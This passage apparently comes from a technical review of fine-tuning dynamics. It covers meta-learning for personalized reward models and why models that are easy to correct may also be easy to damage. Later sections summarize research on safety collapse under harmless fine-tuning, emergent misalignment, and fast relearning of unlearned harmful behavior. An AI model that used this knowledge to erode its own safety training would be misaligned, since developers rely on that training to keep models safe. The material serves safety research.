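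The best learning rate for a reward model may be different, since the loss is different and Kim and colleagues started from adapters that were already trained. Still, at such a low rate, large margins could easily be a bigger obstacle than curvature. With AdamW at ten times the rate, a pair with a margin of −27 would need about as many steps as a pair at −2.7 needs at the current rate, if its gradient stayed steady over a path ten times as long. The gradient is more likely to stay steady when the loss is flat, so flatness might matter more at higher learning rates than it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Testing this would require finding the best learning rate for each starting point, then comparing how many pairs are corrected in ten steps.

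## Training a model to adapt quickly

Flatness and small reward margins are proposed causes of fast correction. A developer can also train a model directly to reach a low loss after a few gradient steps on a new user's data. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn the next one more easily.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, describe it as two nested loops. Each round has four steps:

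1. Sample several tasks, such as users, and split each task's data into a support set and a query set.
2. For each task, copy the shared parameters θ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set.
3. Measure the adapted copy's loss on the query set.
4. Change θ in the direction that lowers the total of these losses.

The last step requires differentiating through the adaptation. With one inner step at learning rate α, each task contributes the gradient (I − αH)∇L(θ′), where θ′ are the adapted parameters, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian at θ. A first-order version takes less computation because it leaves out αH and uses only ∇L(θ′).

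If the support and query losses are the same function L with gradient g at θ, the loss after one step is about

L(θ − αg) ≈ L(θ) − α‖g‖² + (α²/2) gᵀHg

MAML favors a low starting loss, a large gradient and low curvature along that gradient. When two users label the same pair in opposite ways, favoring a low starting loss also favors a small margin. Their average loss is 0.69 if the margin is zero, but 13.5 if it is +27 for one user and −27 for the other.

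These aims can conflict. In the earlier two-number model, the margin is wv for a user who likes humor and −wv for one who doesn't. With w = 0 and α = 0.2, two possible starting points compare as follows for either user:

| | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before adaptation | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Squared gradient length | 0.25 | 1 |
| Curvature along the gradient | 0.25 | 1 |
| Loss after one step | 0.644 | 0.513 |

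Ordinary training on both users' data can't distinguish these starting points, because their losses are equal. The MAML objective is lower at v = 2 because the larger gradient there more than offsets the curvature, which is four times as high.

### Editable Training

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) introduced Editable Training, an early method for making a network's mistakes easy to correct. An edit takes up to ten gradient steps to change the network's prediction for one input. It stops once the desired label is the most likely one, which means the input has crossed the decision boundary.

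During training, the method simulates an edit on each batch and minimizes

ordinary loss + c₁ · max(0, e) + c₂ · D

Here e is the log-probability of the most likely label minus that of the desired label, both measured after the edit, so e is zero if the edit succeeded. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions on other inputs before and after the edit. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each term.

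Sinitsin and colleagues measured the share of edits that succeeded within ten steps, the average number of steps, and the *drawdown*, which is how much one edit changes the error rate on the whole test set. They usually chose the desired label at random, so most edits replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. Every edit in these comparisons succeeded:

| Task and network | Drawdown, ordinary | Drawdown, editable | Steps, ordinary | Steps, editable |
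|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.77 points | 0.86 points | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.80 points | 0.57 points | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 1.67 points | 0.96 points | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| German–English translation | 0.76 BLEU | 0.35 BLEU | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Editable Training reduced the drawdown by 43% to 80% but made edits slightly slower. Its objective penalizes an edit only if it has not succeeded within ten steps, so finishing in three steps rather than four brings no benefit. The team also tuned the optimizers for low drawdown rather than speed.

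A more realistic test used photographs that image classifiers usually get wrong, with the correct label as the target. In this test, training on edits that resembled likely mistakes cut the drawdown from 1.62 to 0.15 points, but the number of steps stayed at about 2.2.

The optimizer also mattered. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, edits with Adam had a drawdown of 19.4 points, compared with 1.77 for RMSProp, a similar method without a running average of the gradients. Sinitsin and colleagues think this average needs more than a few steps to become useful. Ten-step corrections with AdamW could have the same problem.

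### A starting point for new languages

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son et al., 2026) treats each language as a task. It applies first-order MAML to DPO, using preference data mostly from four Romance languages, then adapts the resulting model to a new language with only 100 labelled pairs.

They compared it with two other starting points. One had seen preference data only in the target language. The other, called multitask, used the same multilingual data as MAML but without the inner adaptation step. The test was how often a separately trained reward model preferred the adapted model's answers to those of the original, untrained model. For Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, the win rates were:

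| Target language | MAML | Multitask | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| Catalan | 70.6% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

Comparing MAML with multitask training isolates the effect of the inner step, which was less than one point for French and Catalan but 8 to 21 points for the five languages outside the Romance family. With BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter model, MAML led multitask training by 1 to 5 points on three Romance languages. After adaptation on more data (40,000 pairs), multitask training led by 2 to 3 points.

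The paper's headline gain of 33.4 points comes from a second version, which meta-trains a reward model and then uses it to train the language model. In Indonesian, the win rate was 82.1% with MAML and 48.7% with target-language data only. In Slovak, the two win rates differed by about one point.

These results are about adapting with little data, not in few steps. Gemma took 100 adaptation steps of 40 pairs each, which is about 40 passes through the 100 pairs, and BLOOM took up to 200 steps. Meta-training simulated only one or two steps. The win rates also don't show whether a model learned faster, since one that gave better answers before adaptation may still win afterward without learning faster.

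### Reward models with two weights per user

Cai and colleagues adapted much less of the model. In their method, a user's reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

All users share the functions φ₁ and φ₂, which take their input from an existing reward model. Only the weights w₁ and w₂ differ between users. Meta-training learns both the shared functions and the starting weights, and simulates one adaptation step per user.

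Because the shared functions φ₁ and φ₂ stay fixed during adaptation, the margin is linear in the weights and its gradient is constant. The network therefore contributes no curvature, so all the curvature comes from the loss function. But the two weights can express only differences in taste that the shared functions already capture.

Cai and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a set of conversations rated by 1,287 users, and on Reddit summaries compared by 40 annotators. They left half the users in each dataset out of meta-training. On PRISM, the method's accuracy for these new users was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for one shared model without personalization and 64.5% for the best competing method. On Reddit, with 50 labelled pairs for each new user, the method reached 69.0%, compared with 67.8% for the shared model and 68.6% for the best competing method. A newer reward model raised the method's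 accuracy to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit, but most of the competing methods used the older one.

Training each user's weights separately, without meta-learning, lowered accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 63.1%. The gains from the meta-learned start are modest, as they were for Kim and colleagues' Reddit annotators.

### Distance to the optimum as a rival predictor

Lin and colleagues' theory explains fast adaptation by a different property, the distance from the starting parameters θ₀ to the task's optimum θ*, where the loss on that task is lowest. Suppose the curvature lies between μ and β in every direction and at every point, with μ above zero. Such a loss is *strongly convex* and has a single minimum. If the learning rate η is at most 1/β, plain gradient descent satisfies

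‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

where θₜ are the parameters after t steps. To get within a distance ε of the optimum, it is enough to take

ln(‖θ₀ − θ*‖ / ε) / (ημ)

steps. The bound treats all starting points at the same distance alike, because μ and β apply to the whole region. A start can't gain anything in this theory from being locally flat. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit comes only from a shorter distance and not from a faster rate.

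A one-parameter example shows how a close start can beat a flat one. Let the margin be θ itself and the loss −log σ(θ) + 0.05θ². The second term penalizes large parameters and makes the loss strongly convex, with μ = 0.1. The optimum is at θ = 1.63. With η = 1:

| | Start at −1 | Start at −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the optimum | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| Curvature at the start | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient quotient | 0.33 | 0.10 |
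| Steps until the margin is positive | 2 | 11 |

The start at −20 is about three times flatter than the start at −1 on both measures, but it needs more than five times as many steps to reach a positive margin. The bound guarantees a positive margin after 25 steps from −20 and after 5 steps from −1, so it ranks the two starts correctly but overestimates both step counts.

The starting margin predicts the same order here, because the parameter is the margin. In general, the margin and the distance to the optimum θ* differ. After two steps, the closer start has crossed the decision boundary but is still 1.2 away from the optimum. Distance is also hard to use as a predictor, because finding θ* requires training on the user's data to convergence, while the margin can be measured before the first step.

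To compare starting points across tasks, let V be the variance of the gradient between tasks. The average squared distance from the multitask solution to the tasks' optima is at most V/μ². For small α, MAML reduces this distance by an amount proportional to α if the tasks have a favorable geometry, which Lin and colleagues expect but don't prove. For a start that has seen only the target language, the squared distance is at most 2R/μ, where R is how far its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. They conclude that MAML saves at least

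ln(Rμ / 2V) / (2ημ)

steps compared with this start. But they get this by subtracting one upper bound from another, which compares guarantees and not actual step counts. They also point out that the same argument favors multitask training, so it doesn't explain MAML's lead over multitask training in the experiments.

Language models violate the assumptions behind these results. The theory requires rewards that are linear in the trained parameters, but fine-tuning a network also changes its internal features. The loss is also not strongly convex. Multiplying one of LoRA's two matrices by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so there are many optima and no single distance to them. Without a penalty term, the pairwise loss may have no minimum.

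Even for linear rewards, μ shrinks exponentially as the permitted margins grow. If margins can reach 27, as in Kim and colleagues' more committed model, Lin and colleagues' formula gives a μ about four trillionths of its value when margins are near zero, so the bound guarantees almost no progress in ten steps. Cai and colleagues' method comes closest to meeting the assumptions because its reward is linear in the two weights that adapt.

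### A new user with few labels

In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) also analyze how errors in a shared starting point affect later adaptation. They train an aligner, a small model that adjusts another model's answers, for users who weigh aims such as helpfulness and honesty differently. They group users whose updates are compatible, train one starting point per group, then refine it by repeatedly adapting it to a few examples from each user.

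Their first result gives a condition under which one shared update brings every user in a group closer to the balance of aims that user wants. It is enough that, for each user,

own progress > disagreement × s + C · τ · η

The left side measures how far the user's update moves towards that balance. Disagreement is the distance between the user's update and the group's average, and s is proportional to the length of the gradient of the user's imbalance. C is a constant, τ is the number of local steps per round and η is the learning rate. More local steps or a higher learning rate make the condition harder to meet. Kim and colleagues found that both changes helped, which is consistent with this because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

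The second result concerns a new user who has the same aims but weights them differently. Under further assumptions, Yang and colleagues bound the expected gap between the model this user gets from a few examples and the best one that full data would allow. In a preliminary experiment with 15 users and 20 examples each, training each user's aligner from a shared starting point instead of random values raised the hypervolume, a measure of how well a set of models covers the possible trade-offs, from 0.728 to 0.820. Training from random values is a weak baseline.

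### How averaging differs from meta-learning

FedAvg's updates resemble MAML's, although FedAvg doesn't explicitly optimize for adaptation. If each client takes K plain gradient steps, the shared model moves by the sum of each client's K gradients, averaged over clients. With K = 1, this is ordinary pooled training. With K = 2, each client also contributes a gradient computed after one step of adaptation, which is the gradient that first-order MAML uses.

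In the two-number model at v = 1, with every learning rate at 0.2, averaging with two local steps raises v by 0.0095 per round. First-order MAML raises it by the same amount, and full MAML raises it by 0.019. In all three cases, the two users' changes to w cancel out.

The main difference is that MAML evaluates the adapted copy on data it didn't adapt to, so memorizing the support set doesn't help. Averaging has no such check, but it doesn't need second derivatives or a separate inner learning rate.

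A majority can dominate the result of either method. FedGD addresses this by sampling groups evenly, while Cai and colleagues give more weight to users whose loss is still high after adaptation. Their weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%.

Lin and colleagues compared MAML with a multitask baseline that corresponds to averaging after a single local step, not many. With one local step, Kim also found little difference between averaging and pooled training. MAML's lead over this baseline therefore doesn't show that it would beat FedAvg.

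Sinitsin, Lin, Cai and their colleagues also didn't report flatness or starting margins, so their results can't show whether meta-learned starting points adapt well because they are flat, near the decision boundary or close to the optimum. Lin and colleagues' MAML and multitask reward models would help test this because they were trained on the same data but led to very different win rates in Indonesian. Measuring both models' gradient quotient, margins and headroom before adaptation would show which of these properties differed along with the win rates.

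## Why a model that is easy to correct may also be easy to damage

A small reward margin makes a ranking quick to reverse, whether the ranking is right or wrong. Reversing a pair's label changes its margin from m to −m and the margin's gradient from ∇m to −∇m. At the decision boundary, where m = 0, the weight σ(−m) is 0.5 for either label, so a gradient step towards one answer is as long as a step towards the other.

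Ten steps were enough to adapt Kim and colleagues' averaged model to groups with opposite tastes. If a user had reversed every label by mistake, ten steps would therefore also have taught the model the opposite of that user's taste.

The step formula also predicts that damaging a model takes about as many steps as correcting it. In the model trained with evenly sampled groups, the average margin was −3.65 on wrong pairs and +3.59 on right ones. At ηG = 0.5, correct labels need about 9.2 steps to fix the average wrong pair, and reversed labels need about 9.1 to spoil the average right one. In the committed model, where the averages are −27.02 and +27.90, correction takes about 56 steps and damage about 58. Headroom doesn't distinguish correction from damage either. If every margin is zero, reversing all the labels in both the training and test sets leaves every headroom value unchanged.

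The symmetry holds between a taste and its exact opposite. It doesn't extend to random labels, which move the model slowly because they give pairs conflicting gradients. A model near the boundary is easy to push in either direction along a distinction it already represents.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derived a similar result for language models in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Let p be the probability that a model's answer will meet some standard, such as being safe, given the part already written. A small change in the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, whether the change makes the answer more or less likely to be safe. A very safe model therefore becomes less safe slowly at first, then faster as p falls toward 0.5, with the factor already at 0.09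 when p is 0.9.

### Which loss is flat, and in which direction

Flatness in the loss on the new labels is supposed to help a model change quickly. SAM's flatter models forgot less during fine-tuning, which seems like the opposite effect. But forgetting concerns the loss on the behavior worth keeping, and it depends on the curvature of that loss along the path that training takes.

A model can be quick to correct and still resist damage. Suppose it has two parameters, x and y, and the new loss is −x while the loss on safe behavior is 50y². Training on the new loss moves only x, at a constant rate, so the safety loss doesn't change, even though it is very sharp along y.

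A model can be easy to correct and hard to damage only if the correction and the protected behavior involve different parameter directions. If both concern the same ranking, with reward margin m, the two losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), and any update that lowers one raises the other. Near the boundary, flatness cannot make a single ranking easy to move in only one direction. A developer can still hope for a model whose style is easy to correct and whose refusals of dangerous requests are hard to damage.

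### Basins in large language models

The damage from a parameter change depends heavily on its direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the parameters of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along random directions. At each distance, they tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, and marked every answer as right or wrong.

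The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a *basin*. In their Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower. In their Mistral model, safety had the narrower basin. Larger models had wider basins. Performance declined smoothly instead of collapsing in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the same size as Kim and colleagues' reward model.

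The basins appear in right-or-wrong scores but not in the probabilities the models assign to text, which change smoothly. Margins could explain part of this, since an answer stays the same until some margin crosses zero. Chen and colleagues argue that margins aren't the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer.

They then searched for the most damaging direction. Along it, even the smallest distance they tested destroyed all the abilities. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B gave results between these extremes:

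- The direction from the model to its developer's own further-trained version behaved like a random one.
- Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, led in a direction where the basin was narrower.
- After ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly along the direction of training, but the other abilities survived.

The last result shows that a direction can be close to the worst for safety without being the worst for everything.

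Chen and colleagues also derived a bound on how much any fine-tuning can lower a score. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter before answering. If this model's average score is s before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the parameters by a total distance D, then

score afterwards ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds in every direction, including the worst. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 at D = 0.003 and falls below one half at about 0.004.

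These distances are tiny. With 7 billion parameters, the random noise has a length of about 250, and the model withstands it. One AdamW step that moved every parameter by 0.00001 would have a length of 0.84, more than 200 times the distance at which the guarantee falls below one half. The bound therefore gives almost no information about ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters. It is useful here mainly for showing how much the random case and the worst case differ.

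Training can widen a basin. Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model while adding random noise to its parameters at every step. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it had lost less of its earlier ability than models pretrained with Adam or SAM. They also found that the basin widened as pretraining went on. The study of overtraining found instead that small models became more sensitive to noise, and the difference remains unexplained.

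### How harmless training reaches sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, asked why fine-tuning on harmless data so often damages safety. (The first author is not the Springer who led the overtraining study.) They begin with a null model in which fine-tuning moves the parameters in a random direction. For a step of length a in a model with n parameters, the expected rise in the safety loss is

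a² · Tr(F) / (2n)

where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to its parameters. If safety depends on d directions, a random step has only about d/n of its squared length in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion parameters, that is one millionth, so harmless fine-tuning should almost never matter.

Earlier experiments that Springer and colleagues review contradict this. In one, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals within five gradient steps. In another, changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. A dataset's similarity to safety data also poorly predicted how much damage fine-tuning on it would do.

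Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curve towards them. The example with x and y shows how. Change the new loss from −x to −x + 0.1xy. At x = y = 0 its gradient still has no component along y, so the first step looks safe. As x grows, however, the gradient along y grows with it. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, then for small steps

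x ≈ t, y ≈ −0.05t², safety loss ≈ 0.125t⁴

The safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so training twice as long does 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues proved that, early in training, the safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time if safety depends on a few sharp directions and the curvature of the new loss bends the training path into them. If the new loss had no curvature, the path would stay straight, so flatness of the new loss would both help correction and prevent this kind of damage.

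They didn't measure how strongly real fine-tuning paths curve, because that would take too much compute. A collapse within five steps could also mean that the gradient pointed partly along the sensitive directions from the start. If so, the damage would grow with the square of training time.

Their experiments tested the damage itself. A judge model rated the answers of two small fine-tuned models to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

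| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all parameters | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

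Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems damaged the Qwen model almost as much as fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data, but it hardly affected the Llama model. With LoRA, fine-tuning on two harmless datasets left the Llama model's score unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning unavoidably degrades safety.

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the change in weights lies along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, which Kim and colleagues used, it had no clear relationship to the damage. A developer can compute the score only after a training run, because the calculation uses the fine-tuned weights.

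### Why good and bad training both reverse quickly

Huang and colleagues split the effect of supervised fine-tuning into two parts. Each step raises the score of the token in the training data, which they call the driving force. It also lowers the score of every token in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it, which they call the rebound force. In the simplest case, where each token's score changes independently, the rebound force on safety is

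−p · S_safe + (1 − p) · S_unsafe

Here S_safe is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities, given that the answer will be safe, and S_unsafe is the same for unsafe answers. Each sum is 1 if only one token is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely. For a model that is 90% safe and whose unsafe answers have ten equally likely next tokens, the force is −0.89 if its safe answers always use the same next token and −0.08 if they also have ten equally likely ones. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily than one that refuses in many ways.

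To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to be safer using four datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to varied styles. They then trained the models further on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. The models trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster with either kind of data, even though all started from equal safety rates. This fits the prediction, though the forces are too complex to measure in models of this size.

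Models also quickly lost safe behavior when trained on unsafe answers, and harmful behavior when trained on good ones. Training longer on the original behavior didn't noticeably slow the reversal.

Huang and colleagues trained models, reversed the training until the models' scores were close to where they had started, then trained them again on the original data. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the models relearned. This held for safety, harmful behavior, and positive or negative sentiment. Two models can therefore behave alike on a test but differ in how fast they change, and a model that has unlearned a harmful behavior may relearn it quickly.

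### Why larger margins may not protect

Even if small margins leave a model easy to damage, an early result suggests that training towards larger ones may make it easier to damage, too. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to agree with statements that fit a persona and reject those that don't. Then they reversed the labels and trained again, starting from either the DPO-trained model or the original base model. The loss on the reversed labels fell faster when they started from the DPO-trained model. They found the same with Mistral-7B.

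Im and Li attribute this to the model's internal representations. DPO had moved the representations of the two kinds of statement further apart and made each cluster tighter. This made the two kinds easier for the model to tell apart, which helps it learn whether the labels are right or reversed. For a simplified case where only the final layer is trained, they proved that the guaranteed rate of improvement rises with the distance between the clusters.

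This result is weaker evidence if each model served as its own reference. Both models would then have started at a DPO margin of zero, however strongly the trained model favored its answers, so a faster fall in loss would show that the model's preferences shifted faster, but not that they reversed sooner. However, Im and Li also report that, on real conversations with an assistant, the early steps of training on reversed labels undid most of the earlier training.

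Training that separates the representations can increase both the reward margin and how much each gradient step changes it. A larger margin protects the model from damage only if it grows faster than this sensitivity. That apparently happened in Kim and colleagues' committed model, which made it both resistant to damage and hard to correct.

### The same starting point with different data

The properties of a starting model can't explain why training it on different data produces different results. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) isolated the effect of data in an experiment on *emergent misalignment*. This occurs when a model trained on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

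Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, using a LoRA adapter of rank 1. On 56 questions unrelated to the training data, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. The same adapters then trained for another 107 steps on one of three datasets, each with 1,712 examples. A judge also scored their answers to medical questions from 0 to 100:

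| Data for the 107 steps | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% | about 75 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |

The starting points had identical margins and curvature, and the runs had the same number of steps, so the differences come from the data. Ordinary chat removed about half of the misaligned answers, while correct medical answers removed more than 90%. The correct answers worked even when they addressed different questions from those on which the model had learned bad advice. The sum over pairs predicts this if the gradients from different medical questions are similar.

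A second experiment changed the data before the harmful training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers left the misalignment rate at 26.8%, while replacing them with correct ones lowered it to 19.5%. When half of the bad answers were deleted or replaced, the rates were 26.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Deleting a bad answer only removes its harmful effect on training, while replacing it also adds the helpful effect of a correct answer.

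The repair results come from three training runs per dataset with a very small adapter. Epifano measured them only after all 107 steps, so they don't show how quickly each dataset worked. They also don't show whether the repair lasts. Epifano points to other research in which harmless fine-tuning removed misaligned answers to these same questions, but prompts resembling the harmful training data still triggered misaligned answers.

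### What a developer would have to measure

A developer who wants a model to be easy to correct but hard to damage needs to know how many steps the wanted correction takes and how many steps of unwanted training it takes to reverse the behavior worth protecting. Kim and colleagues' retention rate doesn't measure the second number. It shows how many right pairs survive when the user's labels are correct, but not when the labels are wrong or the data concern something else. To measure the second number, a developer could train copies of the model on data that users might supply, such as ordinary tasks or mislabeled examples, and track the protected behavior.

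Margins would have to be measured separately for each behavior, in units of how far one optimizer step moves them. The useful combination is margins near zero where users legitimately disagree, as they do about humor, and large margins where the answer shouldn't depend on the user. An average over all pairs could hide this combination. Balanced training data might produce it, since disagreement between users kept the averaged model's margins small.

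The developer would also need to check how the correction affects the protected margins over the whole short run, using the real optimizer. Checking only the first step isn't enough if the path curves later, and testing with random noise is a poor guide to what happens in the directions that training takes. For the same reason, curvature in the protected loss matters mainly along the training path.

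A repaired model's score doesn't show how easily it will relapse, so the model also needs to be tested with further training. Epifano's two medical datasets gave almost the same misalignment rate, but one repair could still be less durable than the other.
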